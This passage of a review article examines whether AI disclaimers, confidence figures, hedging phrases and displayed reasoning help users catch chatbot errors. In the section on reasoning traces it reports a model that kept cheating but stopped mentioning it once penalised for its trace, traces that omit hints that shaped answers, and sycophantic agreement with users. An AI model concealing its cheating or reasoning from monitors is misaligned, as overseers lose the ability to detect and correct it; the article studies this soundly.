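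Respondents marked which phrases in sample notices they liked or found helpful, and which they didn't. "Verify the results" received about four favourable marks for every unfavourable one, while "AI can make mistakes", in the same notice, received only 1.5 favourable marks for every unfavourable one. Kelley and colleagues advise companies to avoid repeating vague warnings and to give clear instructions for checking. Some respondents asked how to double-check quickly, how often AI is wrong and which subjects it handles reliably.

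The survey is evidence of which phrases people like, and Google has a commercial interest in notices that don't put people off its products. The phrases people like may not be the ones that work, since the most effective designs in the nutrition experiment by Buçinca and colleagues were the least liked. The survey does suggest what a notice would have to add to be useful to people who already know that chatbots err.

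Of the 890 people who gave a usable answer, about three-quarters said they checked AI output at least sometimes. Some said they checked when a result looked suspicious, which catches absurd errors but misses plausible ones.

### The decline of medical disclaimers

Medical disclaimers have become rarer in chatbots' answers. Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, put 500 medical questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, asking each question three times. The share of answers with a medical disclaimer fell from 26.3% for the single 2022 model to 12.4% for the 2023 models, 7.5% for the 2024 models and 0.97% for the 2025 models. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 gave no disclaimers.

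The frequency of disclaimers had never closely matched the level of danger. Even the 2022 model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, included one in 80.7% of its answers about mental health but only 0.3% of those about drug safety and interactions. The researchers also report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell for questions about medical images, from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 1.05% figure is hard to reconcile with their results for individual models, which imply an average of around 10% because Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash still gave disclaimers often.

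Sharma and colleagues counted only explicit statements that the model was not a medical professional or not qualified to give medical advice, so "I suggest you consult your physician" did not count. Studies with other definitions got very different results. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) found some form of disclaimer or advice to seek care in 99% of answers. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of questions about low back pain, newer models included a health disclaimer in 82.8% of answers to text questions but only 28% of answers to questions with images.

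Chatbots have largely stopped saying "I am not a doctor", but many still tell people to see one. This advice is probably more useful for calibrated reliance than the disclaimer, provided it varies with the case. Telling people to go to hospital now for chest pain, but to see a doctor if a rash lasts two weeks, lets them know what to do and which case is more urgent, which a statement about the model's lack of qualifications doesn't.

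It is unclear why companies let the older wording disappear. MIT researcher Pat Pataranutaporn told O'Donnell, in *AI companies have stopped warning you that their chatbots aren’t doctors*, that companies may be removing disclaimers to win trust and increase use. Sharma and colleagues could not tell which design changes had caused the decline. They want every medical answer to include a disclaimer adapted to how serious the case is, but their study counted disclaimers and did not test whether the warnings protect anyone.

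*But it sounded confident* (Denecke and Gabarron, 2026) reports a survey in which 115 people said whether they would seek a second opinion after reading each of 15 pieces of chatbot advice. The share who said yes ranged from about 50% to 89% for advice with a disclaimer, and from about 41% to 88% for advice without one. The disclaimers differed in wording and appeared on different advice, so the comparison can't isolate their effect. The overlap between the ranges suggests that the advice itself mattered more. The 89% was for a reply that called heartburn "never dangerous" and then added that this was no substitute for a professional opinion. The disclaimer may have influenced readers, but the claim itself was a good reason to seek a second opinion.

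### An experiment that could settle the matter

A convincing test would follow people for several months as they used a chatbot for their own questions. It would randomly assign them to see no notice, a permanent statement that the chatbot can make mistakes, or a notice listing what to check and where. A fourth group could see the notice about what to check only occasionally, to test for alarm fatigue. Unlike in the two-stage test, participants would not have to give their own answer before seeing the chatbot's reply.

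Researchers would then grade the chatbot's replies to questions with checkable answers, and record whether people opened a source and what they finally did. If a notice works, people should reject more wrong replies without rejecting more right ones, and should still do so in the last month of the study.

Such a study would have to be large, because chatbots are now usually right. If people reject about half of the wrong answers, detecting a rise of five percentage points would take roughly 1,600 wrong answers in each group. If 5% of replies are wrong, researchers would have to grade more than 31,000 replies per group. A university would struggle to do this, but a company with hundreds of millions of users could collect that many in a day, with the participants' consent. Researchers could also plant errors in harmless tasks so that they needed fewer replies, although seeing more errors than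 usual might make people warier.

Warnings about personal advice need a separate test, because advice about a quarrel can't be graded when only one side has described it. Researchers could assign people in a quarrel to a flattering or a balanced chatbot, each with or without a warning, and ask both parties a few weeks later whether anyone had apologised. If the warning works, it should move the apology rate among users of the flattering chatbot closer to the rate among users of the balanced one, and have little effect on users of the balanced one.

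## Does stating purpose, limits and confidence help users judge answers?

Gentile suggests replacing vague disclaimers with specific statements of what a tool is for and what it cannot do. In *Disclosures & Disclaimers*, Bo, Kumar and colleagues (2024) report the closest test of this with an LLM, a classroom trial of a chatbot tutor. Other experiments attached information to each answer, such as the model's confidence or the amount of supporting evidence.

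### What a tutor is for

In March and April 2024, 199 students in a university databases course answered a hard question alone, then could revise their answer with help from a tutor built on GPT-4. Before opening the tutor, one group read its full system prompt, the instructions a developer gives a model before the conversation starts. Another group read a short summary of the tutor's goals (hints, clarifications and learning strategies) and restrictions (no code, no direct solutions, no off-topic conversation). A third read an unrelated text. Everyone had to stay on the reading page for at least 20 seconds. In each group, some students had a version of the tutor that ended every reply with a reminder to check its accuracy.

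The tutor often gave bad advice on this question, which had five options, including "None of these", and allowed more than one answer. Students tended to ask it whether a particular option was correct, and it tended to agree. On average, students lost 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers, while their confidence in those answers rose by 0.94 points on a seven-point scale.

Neither disclosure measurably affected students' marks or the number of changes they made. Confidence rose less among students who read the full system prompt than among those who read the unrelated text. This was an improvement because the tutor's advice was poor, but the trial can't show whether the prompt would also have reduced confidence in good advice. Students who read the prompt were also more likely to put the question in their own words instead of pasting it in. A few took the restrictions as a challenge,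 and one reported getting the tutor to write code.

The disclosures also raised expectations. Students who read either disclosure raised their ratings of how helpful the tutor would be by 0.36 points, compared with 0.03 among the others. After using the tutor, students who had read a disclosure lowered their ratings by 1.28 points, and the others lowered theirs by 0.83. A statement of purpose can apparently promote a tool even when half of the statement lists what the tool won't do.

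The reminder in each reply may have had a larger effect. Students who saw it lost 0.05 of a mark, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't. A difference this large would arise by chance about 6% of the time (p = 0.06). Students who saw the reminder also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words instead of 22.

This is weak evidence against Gentile's proposal. Students read the disclosures before using the tutor, while Gentile wants the information on the screen throughout. GPT-4 is also several generations old, and a current model might have answered the question correctly. More importantly, the restrictions described what the tutor would refuse to do, but did not warn students that it was likely to agree with whichever option they suggested. The trial therefore tested statements of purpose and restrictions, but hardly tested statements about the limits of the tutor's ability.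 Students did ask for information about performance. One told Bo, Kumar and colleagues that "a % confidence in its answer would be nice."

*Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) tested a structured account of the risks of LLMs in an experiment with 500 people looking for health information. The account lowered trust, especially when the risks concerned health, but did not make people more confident about deciding when to rely on an LLM. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust, and they didn't feel better able to decide either. The researchers measured how confident people felt about these decisions, which may differ from how well they made them.

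### Confidence calibration

Unlike an account of general risks, a confidence figure can vary from one answer to the next. Confidence calibration is the match between stated confidence and accuracy: of the answers a well-calibrated model marks as 80% sure, 80% are right. A language model doesn't automatically produce such a figure, and developers can get one in several ways, which *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) reviews:

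- For a multiple-choice question, software can read the probability the model gives to each of the letters A to D as the next piece of text, then rescale the four probabilities so that they add up to 100%.
- For a short written answer, software can show the model its own answer, ask whether it is true or false, and read the probability of "true".
- Software can ask the same question several times and measure how far the answers agree in meaning.
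- Anyone can ask the model to state a percentage. This works even when the developer doesn't give access to the probabilities.

These methods can give different figures for the same answer, and so can small changes in how someone asks. *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?* (2026) asked six models how sure they were that code they had written dealt with a particular statistical problem. In 331 cases, a model chose "N/A" when asked for a percentage but gave a level of confidence when asked for a category. So a designer's choice between a percentage and a word could determine whether users see any doubt.

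One standard researchers use to judge confidence figures is expected calibration error, which compares stated confidence with actual accuracy. They group answers by stated confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its group. Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and 80% of them are right, and gives another 40 with 60% confidence and 60% of them are right. The gaps are 10 points and 0, so the calibration error is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 points.

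The other standard is discrimination, usually measured by the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence figure than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means every right answer has a higher figure than every wrong one.

### What a good figure is worth

Suppose a user answers 70% of questions correctly without help. A model is right on 90% of one half of the questions and 50% of the other half, or 70% overall. The user would score 70% by always following the model or by never following it. But a user who follows the model only on the half where it does better, and answers the rest alone, would be right on 90% of the first half and 70% of the second, or 80% overall.

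To do this, the user has to know which half a question belongs to. The table is calculated for a user who follows the model whenever its stated confidence is higher than their own 70%.

| Indicator | Shown on the strong half | Shown on the weak half | User right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches accuracy on each half | 90% | 50% | 80% |
| Always 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| Always 70% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
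| Right order but too high | 99% | 80% | 70% |

The indicator that always shows 90% doesn't improve the user's accuracy, because the user always follows the model. The one that always shows 70% doesn't improve it either, even though it is perfectly calibrated because the model is right 70% of the time. Good calibration alone can't help anyone choose between answers. The last indicator discriminates as well as the first, but a user who takes its figures at face value follows the model on both halves. If they learned that the model is right only half the time when the indicator shows 80%, they would reach 80% accuracy overall. A developer with enough graded answers could correct those figures before displaying them, but relabelling wouldn't help an indicator that shows the same number every time.

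The gain also depends on the user being good at questions the model often gets wrong. If the user got 90% of the questions right in the model's strong half and 50% in its weak half, a perfect indicator would add nothing, because the user would do equally well with or without the model in both halves.

### How good the figures are

Some real models behave like the indicator that always shows 90%. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when simply asked for a percentage, whether or not their answers are right.

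Larger models are generally better calibrated, but not consistently. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) asked 15 leading models for their confidence in their answers to 200 questions. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones, and several models scored worse than a baseline that guessed at random but stated its confidence correctly. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, so a more accurate model doesn't necessarily give users a more useful confidence indicator.

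Models' stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than chance, but far from perfectly. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, of 0.75 for GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 on multiple-choice questions and 0.78 for a version of GPT-4o on trivia. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra picked open problems in geometry that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of solving, then attempted them. Its stated chances had an AUC of 0.714, similar to the older models' scores but on much harder material. That is respectable, because the model had already left out the problems it thought it couldn't solve, which would have been the easiest to rank low.

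In the worked example, the indicator that matches accuracy has an AUC of about 0.74, counting ties as half. Existing confidence figures are therefore about good enough to produce that kind of gain, if users have a reasonable alternative and use the figures well.

Confidence signals are not good enough for developers to simply hide the doubtful answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives the example of a system with a 25% error rate and a well-calibrated confidence signal. Cutting the error rate to 5% by withholding low-confidence answers would also withhold more than half of the correct ones. This is an argument for showing users how uncertain each answer is instead, and letting them decide which ones to check.

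### "I'm not sure, but"

A chatbot can also express doubt in words. In *I'm Not Sure, But*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) gave 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any source to answer. Most participants also saw answers from a fictional AI search engine, four of which were right. For one group, half of the AI's answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". For another, half began with an impersonal version such as "It's not clear, but it seems".

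| | Agreed with the AI | Answered correctly |
|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no doubt expressed | 80.9% | 63.9% |
| "I'm not sure, but" on half of answers | 74.8% | 72.8% |
| "It's not clear, but" on half of answers | 77.6% | 67.9% |
| No AI | 58.4% (by coincidence) | 74.2% |

The first-person phrase raised accuracy by nearly nine points. The impersonal version had smaller effects, which could be due to chance. Kim and colleagues found that people who sometimes saw the first-person phrase did better than people who never saw it on questions the AI got wrong, and no worse on questions it got right.

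This is surprising because the phrase contained no information about whether an answer was right. The researchers chose at random which answers would have it, so it appeared on right answers as often as on wrong ones. It seems to have worked by prompting people to check. Participants in the first-person group reported searching the internet for 34% of the answers with the phrase and 23% of those without it. In effect, the phrase was a general warning shown on only some answers, to people who had a search engine and an AI that was wrong half the time.

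The same phrase could lower users' accuracy if the AI were right more often. Within the first-person group, participants' accuracy was 8.4 points higher with the phrase when the AI was wrong, but 3.0 points lower with it when the AI was right. If those rough estimates held elsewhere, adding the phrase at random would reduce overall accuracy once the AI was right more than about 74% of the time. Participants in this group were also less willing to use the system again than people who never saw the phrase.

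Attaching the phrase only to wrong answers should work better than attaching it at random, though perhaps not by much at first. Combining the estimates for right answers without the phrase and wrong answers with it gives an accuracy of about 72%, compared with about 69% for random use. People might take the phrase more seriously once they found out it was reliable.

### What people infer from an ordinary answer

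Steyvers and colleagues studied wording that matched the model's confidence. They first asked people to read a model's ordinary explanations, with no confidence figure, and estimate the probability that each answer was right. People mostly overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions. Their estimates distinguished right answers from wrong ones with an AUC of about 0.59 or 0.60, far below that of the models' own confidence scores, so the explanations left out most of the information about reliability that the software could have shown.

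Longer explanations made people more confident in what they read, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. A chatbot that explains every answer at length will therefore tend to look more reliable than it is.

In further experiments, the explanations began with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". The researchers assigned these phrases regardless of the model's actual confidence, and people's estimates followed the wording closely. The researchers then kept only the judgements in which the wording matched the model's confidence, to simulate a chatbot that sounded as confident as its probabilities warranted. In these judgements, people's estimates were closer to the model's real accuracy, and people were better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

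The simulation is encouraging, but nobody in it used such a chatbot or had a chance to learn that its wording was reliable. The researchers also chose questions spread fairly evenly across confidence levels, which probably makes confidence more informative than it would be on an ordinary mix of questions.

Better estimates might also have changed few decisions. On the multiple-choice questions, participants chose the same option as the model 82% of the time after seeing its answer. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time and the model 39%. They knew too little about the subjects to do better than the model, so even a perfect confidence figure could have helped them only by prompting them to look elsewhere, which the experiment didn't allow. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) cites an earlier study with a similar pattern, in which confidence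 scores brought trust closer to accuracy but didn't improve decisions, because people couldn't tell which answers were right among those with similar scores.

Showing uncertainty can also lead people to check answers less. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) compared uncertainty shown for single words, for the relations stated in an answer and for the answer as a whole. Marking single words made people agree with the AI more often without helping them find errors. Marking relations didn't increase agreement, but people clicked fewer links and searched the web less. They seem to have treated the AI's own doubts as a substitute for an outside source. That would be a reasonable way to save time with an excellent indicator, but it's risky with one whose AUC is 0.75.

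### Accuracy on similar cases

A system can also tell users about its limits by showing how often it has been right on similar cases. *Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 272 participants, who judged from a table of facts whether a person earned more than $80,000. The AI was a conventional statistical model, not an LLM, and was right 80% of the time. The researchers trained a second, simpler model to predict the AI's mistakes. This model sorted the people being judged into groups with similar characteristics, and the screen showed the AI's accuracy for the relevant group.

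| What people saw | Average score |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% |
| AI's prediction | 79.0% |
| Prediction, after learning that the AI is right 80% of the time | 79.6% |
| Prediction and the AI's confidence | 82.5% |
| Prediction and the AI's accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% |

Only the two groups that saw a figure for each case did significantly better than people without AI. They also did slightly better than the AI's own 80%, so the figures seem to have helped them combine the AI's judgement with their own.

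The statement about overall accuracy made people follow the AI more often but didn't help them tell its good predictions from its bad ones. This matters for Gentile's proposal because the performance figures in a developer's documentation usually also measure overall accuracy.

Showing the AI's confidence or its accuracy on similar cases helped people reject wrong predictions when the figure was low, but made them more likely to follow wrong predictions when it was misleadingly high. Behzad and colleagues had selected the AI's eight errors so that the figures were suitably low for about half of them and misleadingly high for the rest. When the AI's confidence was low, people who saw it had about 40% lower odds of following a wrong prediction than people who saw only the prediction. When it was misleadingly high, their odds were 2.8 times as great. For accuracy on similar cases, the odds were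 45% lower and 1.9 times as great. Both displays also roughly doubled the odds of following the AI when it was right.

The participants had advantages that most chatbot users lack. After each of 50 cases, including ten for practice, they learned whether they had been right, so they could learn how far to trust a figure of 65%. Without help, they also did nearly as well as the AI. The method needs a large set of past cases with known outcomes. A company could build one for a chatbot that answers questions about its refund policy by grading a few thousand old conversations. For a general chatbot, it is harder to tell which past questions are similar to a new one and which answers were right.

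### Learning that the figures are wrong

An obvious remedy for an unreliable confidence figure is to tell users that it is unreliable. Li, Yang and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, which reports two experiments with 126 people each. Participants decided whether each of a series of photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco, then saw a suggestion from an AI that was right 70% of the time. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% for some participants, 70% for others and 80% for the rest.

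In the first experiment, nobody explained this to participants. Only 26% of those with the overconfident AI recognised that it was overconfident, and only 29% of those with the underconfident AI recognised that it was underconfident. People with the overconfident AI adopted more of its suggestions, including more of its wrong ones, and those with the underconfident AI adopted fewer. The AI improved participants' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points when its confidence matched its own accuracy, but by only 7.2 points when it was overconfident and 6.5 when it was underconfident.

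In the second experiment, the researchers told people at the start whether their AI was overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated, and gave them feedback on ten practice photographs. About three-quarters of those with a miscalibrated AI now recognised the problem, but they lost trust in the AI's suggestions, which were as accurate as before. People with the overconfident AI followed fewer wrong suggestions but rejected more right ones. Their accuracy improved by 8.0 points, which was not measurably more than in the first experiment.

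The researchers told people using the underconfident AI, in effect, that it was better than it claimed to be. That was a reason to follow it more, but their trust in its suggestions fell from 4.99 to 4.42, almost exactly the level in the overconfident group. They seem to have understood only that something was wrong with the AI. The training video that listed the limits of cruise control made drivers wary in a similarly general way.

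Li and colleagues argue that users still need to know when confidence figures are unreliable, but that the real solution is better calibration. Their results support the second point more strongly. A developer who knows that answers marked "80%" are right only 70% of the time can display 70% instead, which spares users a correction they are bad at making. Participants whom the researchers correctly told that their AI was well calibrated kept both their trust in it and their gain in accuracy.

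### Showing the evidence for each claim

Some displays show users how well the evidence supports an answer instead of stating confidence. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) built one for people who use LLMs to read scientific papers. Their system, PaperTrail, splits an answer into separate claims and matches these to claims and evidence in the papers. Users can see which claims have no support and which relevant points the answer left out.

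Twenty-six NASA researchers and engineers used PaperTrail for one task and an interface with ordinary source citations for another. In each task, they had about 20 minutes to improve a 300-word text that an LLM had written about four papers on Mars exploration. They trusted the LLM less with PaperTrail (3.68 on a seven-point scale, compared with 4.22 with citations) but left about as much of its text unchanged. On the study's measure of reliance, where 1 means no edits, they scored 0.75 with PaperTrail and 0.73 with citations. They also found PaperTrail harder to use.

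More than half of the participants mentioned the time limit, and many complained that the system was slow. One said they had "depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Others found the screen cluttered. Participants had learned that the draft might be wrong, but fixing it meant reading parts of four technical papers, and they didn't have time.

However, Martin-Boyle and colleagues measured how much people edited, not whether they edited the right things. Someone who left a sentence alone after using PaperTrail to confirm it was correct would count as relying on the LLM just as much as someone who never checked. The study shows that lower trust didn't lead to more editing, but with so few participants and no measure of edit quality, it can't show that the display failed to improve the texts.

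A simpler display had a much larger effect on what people believed. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond "Made with AI"*, asked 81 people to rate short texts about silk, matcha and quantum computing from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some texts were true, and others contained polished falsehoods, such as a made-up Chinese dynasty. Each participant saw one text with no label, one with a "Made with AI" banner, and one with a panel showing how many of the text's claims had been verified, such as "5 / 5".

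| | Rating of false texts | Rating of true texts | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| No label | 6.28 | 5.78 | -0.50 |
| "Made with AI" banner | 5.04 | 6.70 | +1.66 |
| Panel of verified claims | 3.93 | 8.08 | +4.15 |

Without a label, people couldn't tell true texts from false ones. The panel lowered the ratings of false texts and raised those of true ones, which a general warning is not designed to do.

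But the panel was always right, because the researchers set it by hand. They also built a working version, which searches the web for each claim, gives more weight to reputable sites, and lowers the score if the model contradicts itself when asked the same question five times. On 200 answers from a language model, 41 of them false, this score had an AUC of 0.535, barely better than chance. The amount of supporting evidence was no help by itself (0.47), because many web pages also support popular misconceptions. Checking whether the model contradicted itself worked slightly better (0.60). The score also took 17 to 26 seconds to calculate.

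The experiment therefore shows that people believe a panel of this kind, and a panel driven by the working score would often have led them to believe false texts. A smaller problem with the comparison is that the only false text shown with the panel was the one about matcha, so part of the difference may come from the topic. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge both limits and describe the result as an upper bound on what the panel could achieve.

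### What a low reading lets people do

Lower trust improves decisions only if people mainly lose trust in wrong answers and have something better to fall back on. The income task often met both conditions, because the figures usually distinguished good predictions from bad ones and people could make a fair guess themselves. Participants who answered multiple-choice questions outside their own field had little to fall back on, and PaperTrail's users had the papers but not the time to read them. "I'm not sure, but" was an exception. The phrase did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones, but it prompted people to use a search engine when the AI was as likely to be wrong as right.

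Disclaimers, lists of risks and hedging phrases can only make people doubt an answer, while confidence figures and panels of verified claims can also give them a reason to accept one. Much of the benefit in the income task and in the ratings of true texts came from this reassurance. As models improve, cues that can only lower trust will become less useful. But cues that can raise trust are dangerous when they are wrong, so a developer should measure how often an indicator gives a high reading to a wrong answer before showing it to anyone.

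A figure of 60% would be a fair warning to the employee asking about rent, but they would have to research the whole question again. A line such as "This answer assumes that you are self-employed" would show them what to correct. None of these experiments tested that kind of cue. A fairly simple experiment could give people questions in which a missing fact changes the answer, and compare a percentage, a hedging phrase and a line naming the fact. The correct answers would need such lines too, to show whether people simply distrusted every answer that had one.

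## Does showing the model's reasoning help users find errors?

Chatbots already give reasons for most of their answers, usually much longer ones than "This answer assumes that you are self-employed." In experiments, these reasons have mostly made people more willing to accept answers, with less effect on how often they reject wrong ones. The main exceptions are links to sources and reasons that visibly contradict themselves.

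### What users see in late 2026

A reason can reach the user in five forms:

- An explanation that the model writes as part of its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, point out that such text argues for the answer and may not describe how the model arrived at it.
- A raw reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its final answer. Traces can be very long. Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *ReTrace*, cite an average of more than 15,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) for one small model on mathematical questions.
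- A summary of the trace, usually written by a second model.
- A structured view, which rearranges the trace into labelled steps, a diagram or a timeline.
- Cited sources, which users can open and compare with the answer.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users summaries instead of full reasoning traces, according to *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*. DeepSeek's R1 is one of the few models whose full trace users can read. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that the summaries developers receive from Claude are about a fifth as long as the reasoning and can omit important parts of it.

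When OpenAI released its first reasoning model in 2024, it hid the raw reasoning trace from users. Its stated reasons included user experience, competitive advantage and a wish to monitor the trace for signs of misbehaviour. OpenAI argued that monitoring works only if the company does not train the trace to look acceptable, and it did not want to show users a trace without that training.

Later OpenAI research, described in Naru News' *An AI's "thinking" text* (2026), supports the point about monitoring. When researchers penalised a model during training for what it wrote in its trace, it cheated less but did not stop, and it no longer mentioned cheating in the trace. A company that showed raw traces to millions of customers would be under pressure to tidy them up, and could lose the evidence it most needs.

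A summary can include only what the model has written out. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved Astra's performance but also meant that the model would reveal less of its "thinking". ChatGPT now offers Astra as GPT-6. In *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, Constantin (2026) reports that safety researchers also say Astra reasons less in visible text, and adds that OpenAI's chief scientist and co-authors asked developers in a 2025 paper to report such changes. Mills (2026) writes in *AI models are becoming unknowable* that models may be getting safer but harder to monitor. The reasoning display could therefore become less informative for users without any change to the screen.

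### A true reason and a useful one

A faithful reason, one that matches what produced the answer, does not necessarily help the user catch a mistake, and an unfaithful one sometimes can, as a small problem shows. A shop cuts the price of an £80 coat by 25%, then takes another 10% off the reduced price. The coat now costs £54, because £80 × 0.75 = £60 and £60 × 0.9 = £54. Suppose that a chatbot answers £52 and gives one of these reasons:

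- "The reductions add up to 35%. 35% of £80 is £28, and £80 − £28 = £52."
- "25% off £80 leaves £60. 10% of £60 is £8, and £60 − £8 = £52."

If the model added the percentages, the reason that mentions 35% is faithful. But a user who checks each sum will find it correct. The mistake was adding the percentages, and only someone who knows that the later reduction applies to the already reduced price will notice it.

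Suppose the user had written "I make it £52", and the model adopted this figure and made up working to fit it. The reason that mentions £8 is then unfaithful, because it played no part in producing the answer. Yet it is more useful for catching the error, since anyone who can work out 10% of £60 will get £6 rather than £8, and so £54.

Faithfulness matters more when the user wants to correct the cause of an error. If the model was agreeing with the user's guess, pointing out the £8 may fix this answer, but the model may still agree with the user's next guess. If the chatbot's "yes" about deducting rent did not depend on the assumption that the user was self-employed, correcting that assumption might leave the answer unchanged.

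### How often traces mention a hint

Researchers cannot easily see what produced an answer, so they add a hint to a question and look at the cases where the model changes its answer to match. They then check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint.

In Anthropic's 2025 test, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in only a quarter of such cases. *AIの「考え中」の文* (科学なるほど新聞, 2026), the Japanese version of the Naru News article, gives 39% for DeepSeek R1. It also reports that Claude's traces that left out the hint were about 1.4 times as long as those that mentioned it, and often worked through the options one by one. Users therefore can't treat a trace's length or apparent care as a sign that it is faithful.

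Newer results are better but vary widely. *Lie to Me* (2026) tested 12 models and found that their traces acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of 10,276 cases. The rate ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. For DeepSeek R1 it was 74.8%, nearly double the figure from Anthropic's test, so the result depends heavily on how researchers run the test. It also depends on how they judge the traces, since one method gave 81.0% for OLMo-3.1-32B-Think and another gave 71.9%.

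Whether users can learn about a hint also depends heavily on which text they can see. By another count in *Lie to Me*, the hint appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers, so someone who saw only the answer and its explanation would usually not learn that a hint had influenced it. A summary of the trace may leave the hint out. Hints are also unusually easy to look for, and a trace that mentions one may still misdescribe everything else that shaped the answer.

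### Explanations, links and contradictions

Kim and colleagues tested whether explanations and sources help people catch wrong answers. They gave 308 people in the United States eight yes-or-no questions each, chosen because most people in a pilot study had got them wrong. A fictional chatbot called Theta answered every question, and half its answers were wrong. Each answer came with a paragraph of explanation, three links, both or neither.

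| Shown with the answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Average time when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 53 seconds |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 63 seconds |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 83 seconds |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 86 seconds |

Explanations made people more likely to agree with Theta, whether its answer was right or wrong. Sources made people more likely to agree with right answers and less likely to agree with wrong ones, but added about half a minute to the time they spent on each wrong answer. With no explanation or sources, people agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right, probably because the questions had surprising answers.

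Showing sources alone prevented overreliance best. Theta was right half the time, and people answered correctly 52.6% of the time with sources alone and 51.5% with both sources and an explanation. If the rates in the table held for a more accurate chatbot, showing both would lead to more correct answers than sources alone once the chatbot was right more than about 57% of the time.

Most of the participants (189 of the 308) never opened a link. When Theta was wrong, people who opened one still usually answered incorrectly, but they were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who saw links but did not open them. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the links may not explain the whole difference. The links were also real and mostly accurate, which users cannot always count on.

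Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two-thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. People agreed with a wrong answer 69.7% of the time when its explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it did not. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so other differences between the questions may account for some of the gap.

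### Traces and opposing arguments

Unlike Kim and colleagues' study, *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* tested reasoning traces, with five groups of 25 people. The problems came from an entrance exam for India's top engineering colleges. The participants were high school graduates, who knew enough science to follow an argument but usually not enough to solve the problems. Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

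| Shown with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judged correctly overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The paper concludes that traces persuade people without informing them, and that only the arguments for and against an answer helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Its figures do not fit this conclusion well. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers by nearly 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, and people who saw it judged answers as accurately as those who saw the arguments for and against. Each acceptance rate is based on only about 100 judgements, so most of the differences in the table could be due to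 chance.

The arguments for and against still deserve a larger trial. Participants who saw them accepted wrong answers least often, and a developer could add them to every answer without knowing which answers were wrong. The summary, which most resembles what the leading products show, improved accuracy by only 2.4 points over no explanation. But GPT-4o mini wrote the summaries, in fewer than 250 words, and a better summary might improve accuracy more.

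### Making the reasoning easier to follow

Perhaps people miss errors because raw traces are hard to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025), R1's traces took more mental effort and were more frustrating than summaries, explanations written afterwards, or traces that a program generated to be correct.

Felder and colleagues built ReTrace, a tool that divides a reasoning trace into phases such as defining the problem and checking the answer. Users see a summary of each phase and can open it to read the original text. Eighteen people tried the raw trace and two versions of ReTrace, one with nested blocks and one with a timeline. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with ReTrace, and the nested blocks significantly reduced their workload. The time they took did not differ significantly.

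But ReTrace did not help them judge the answers. Seventeen of the 18 judged the answer correctly with the raw trace, 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were too easy to reveal an improvement. In one, someone sold 48 hair clips in the first month and half as many in the second, and the task was to find the total.

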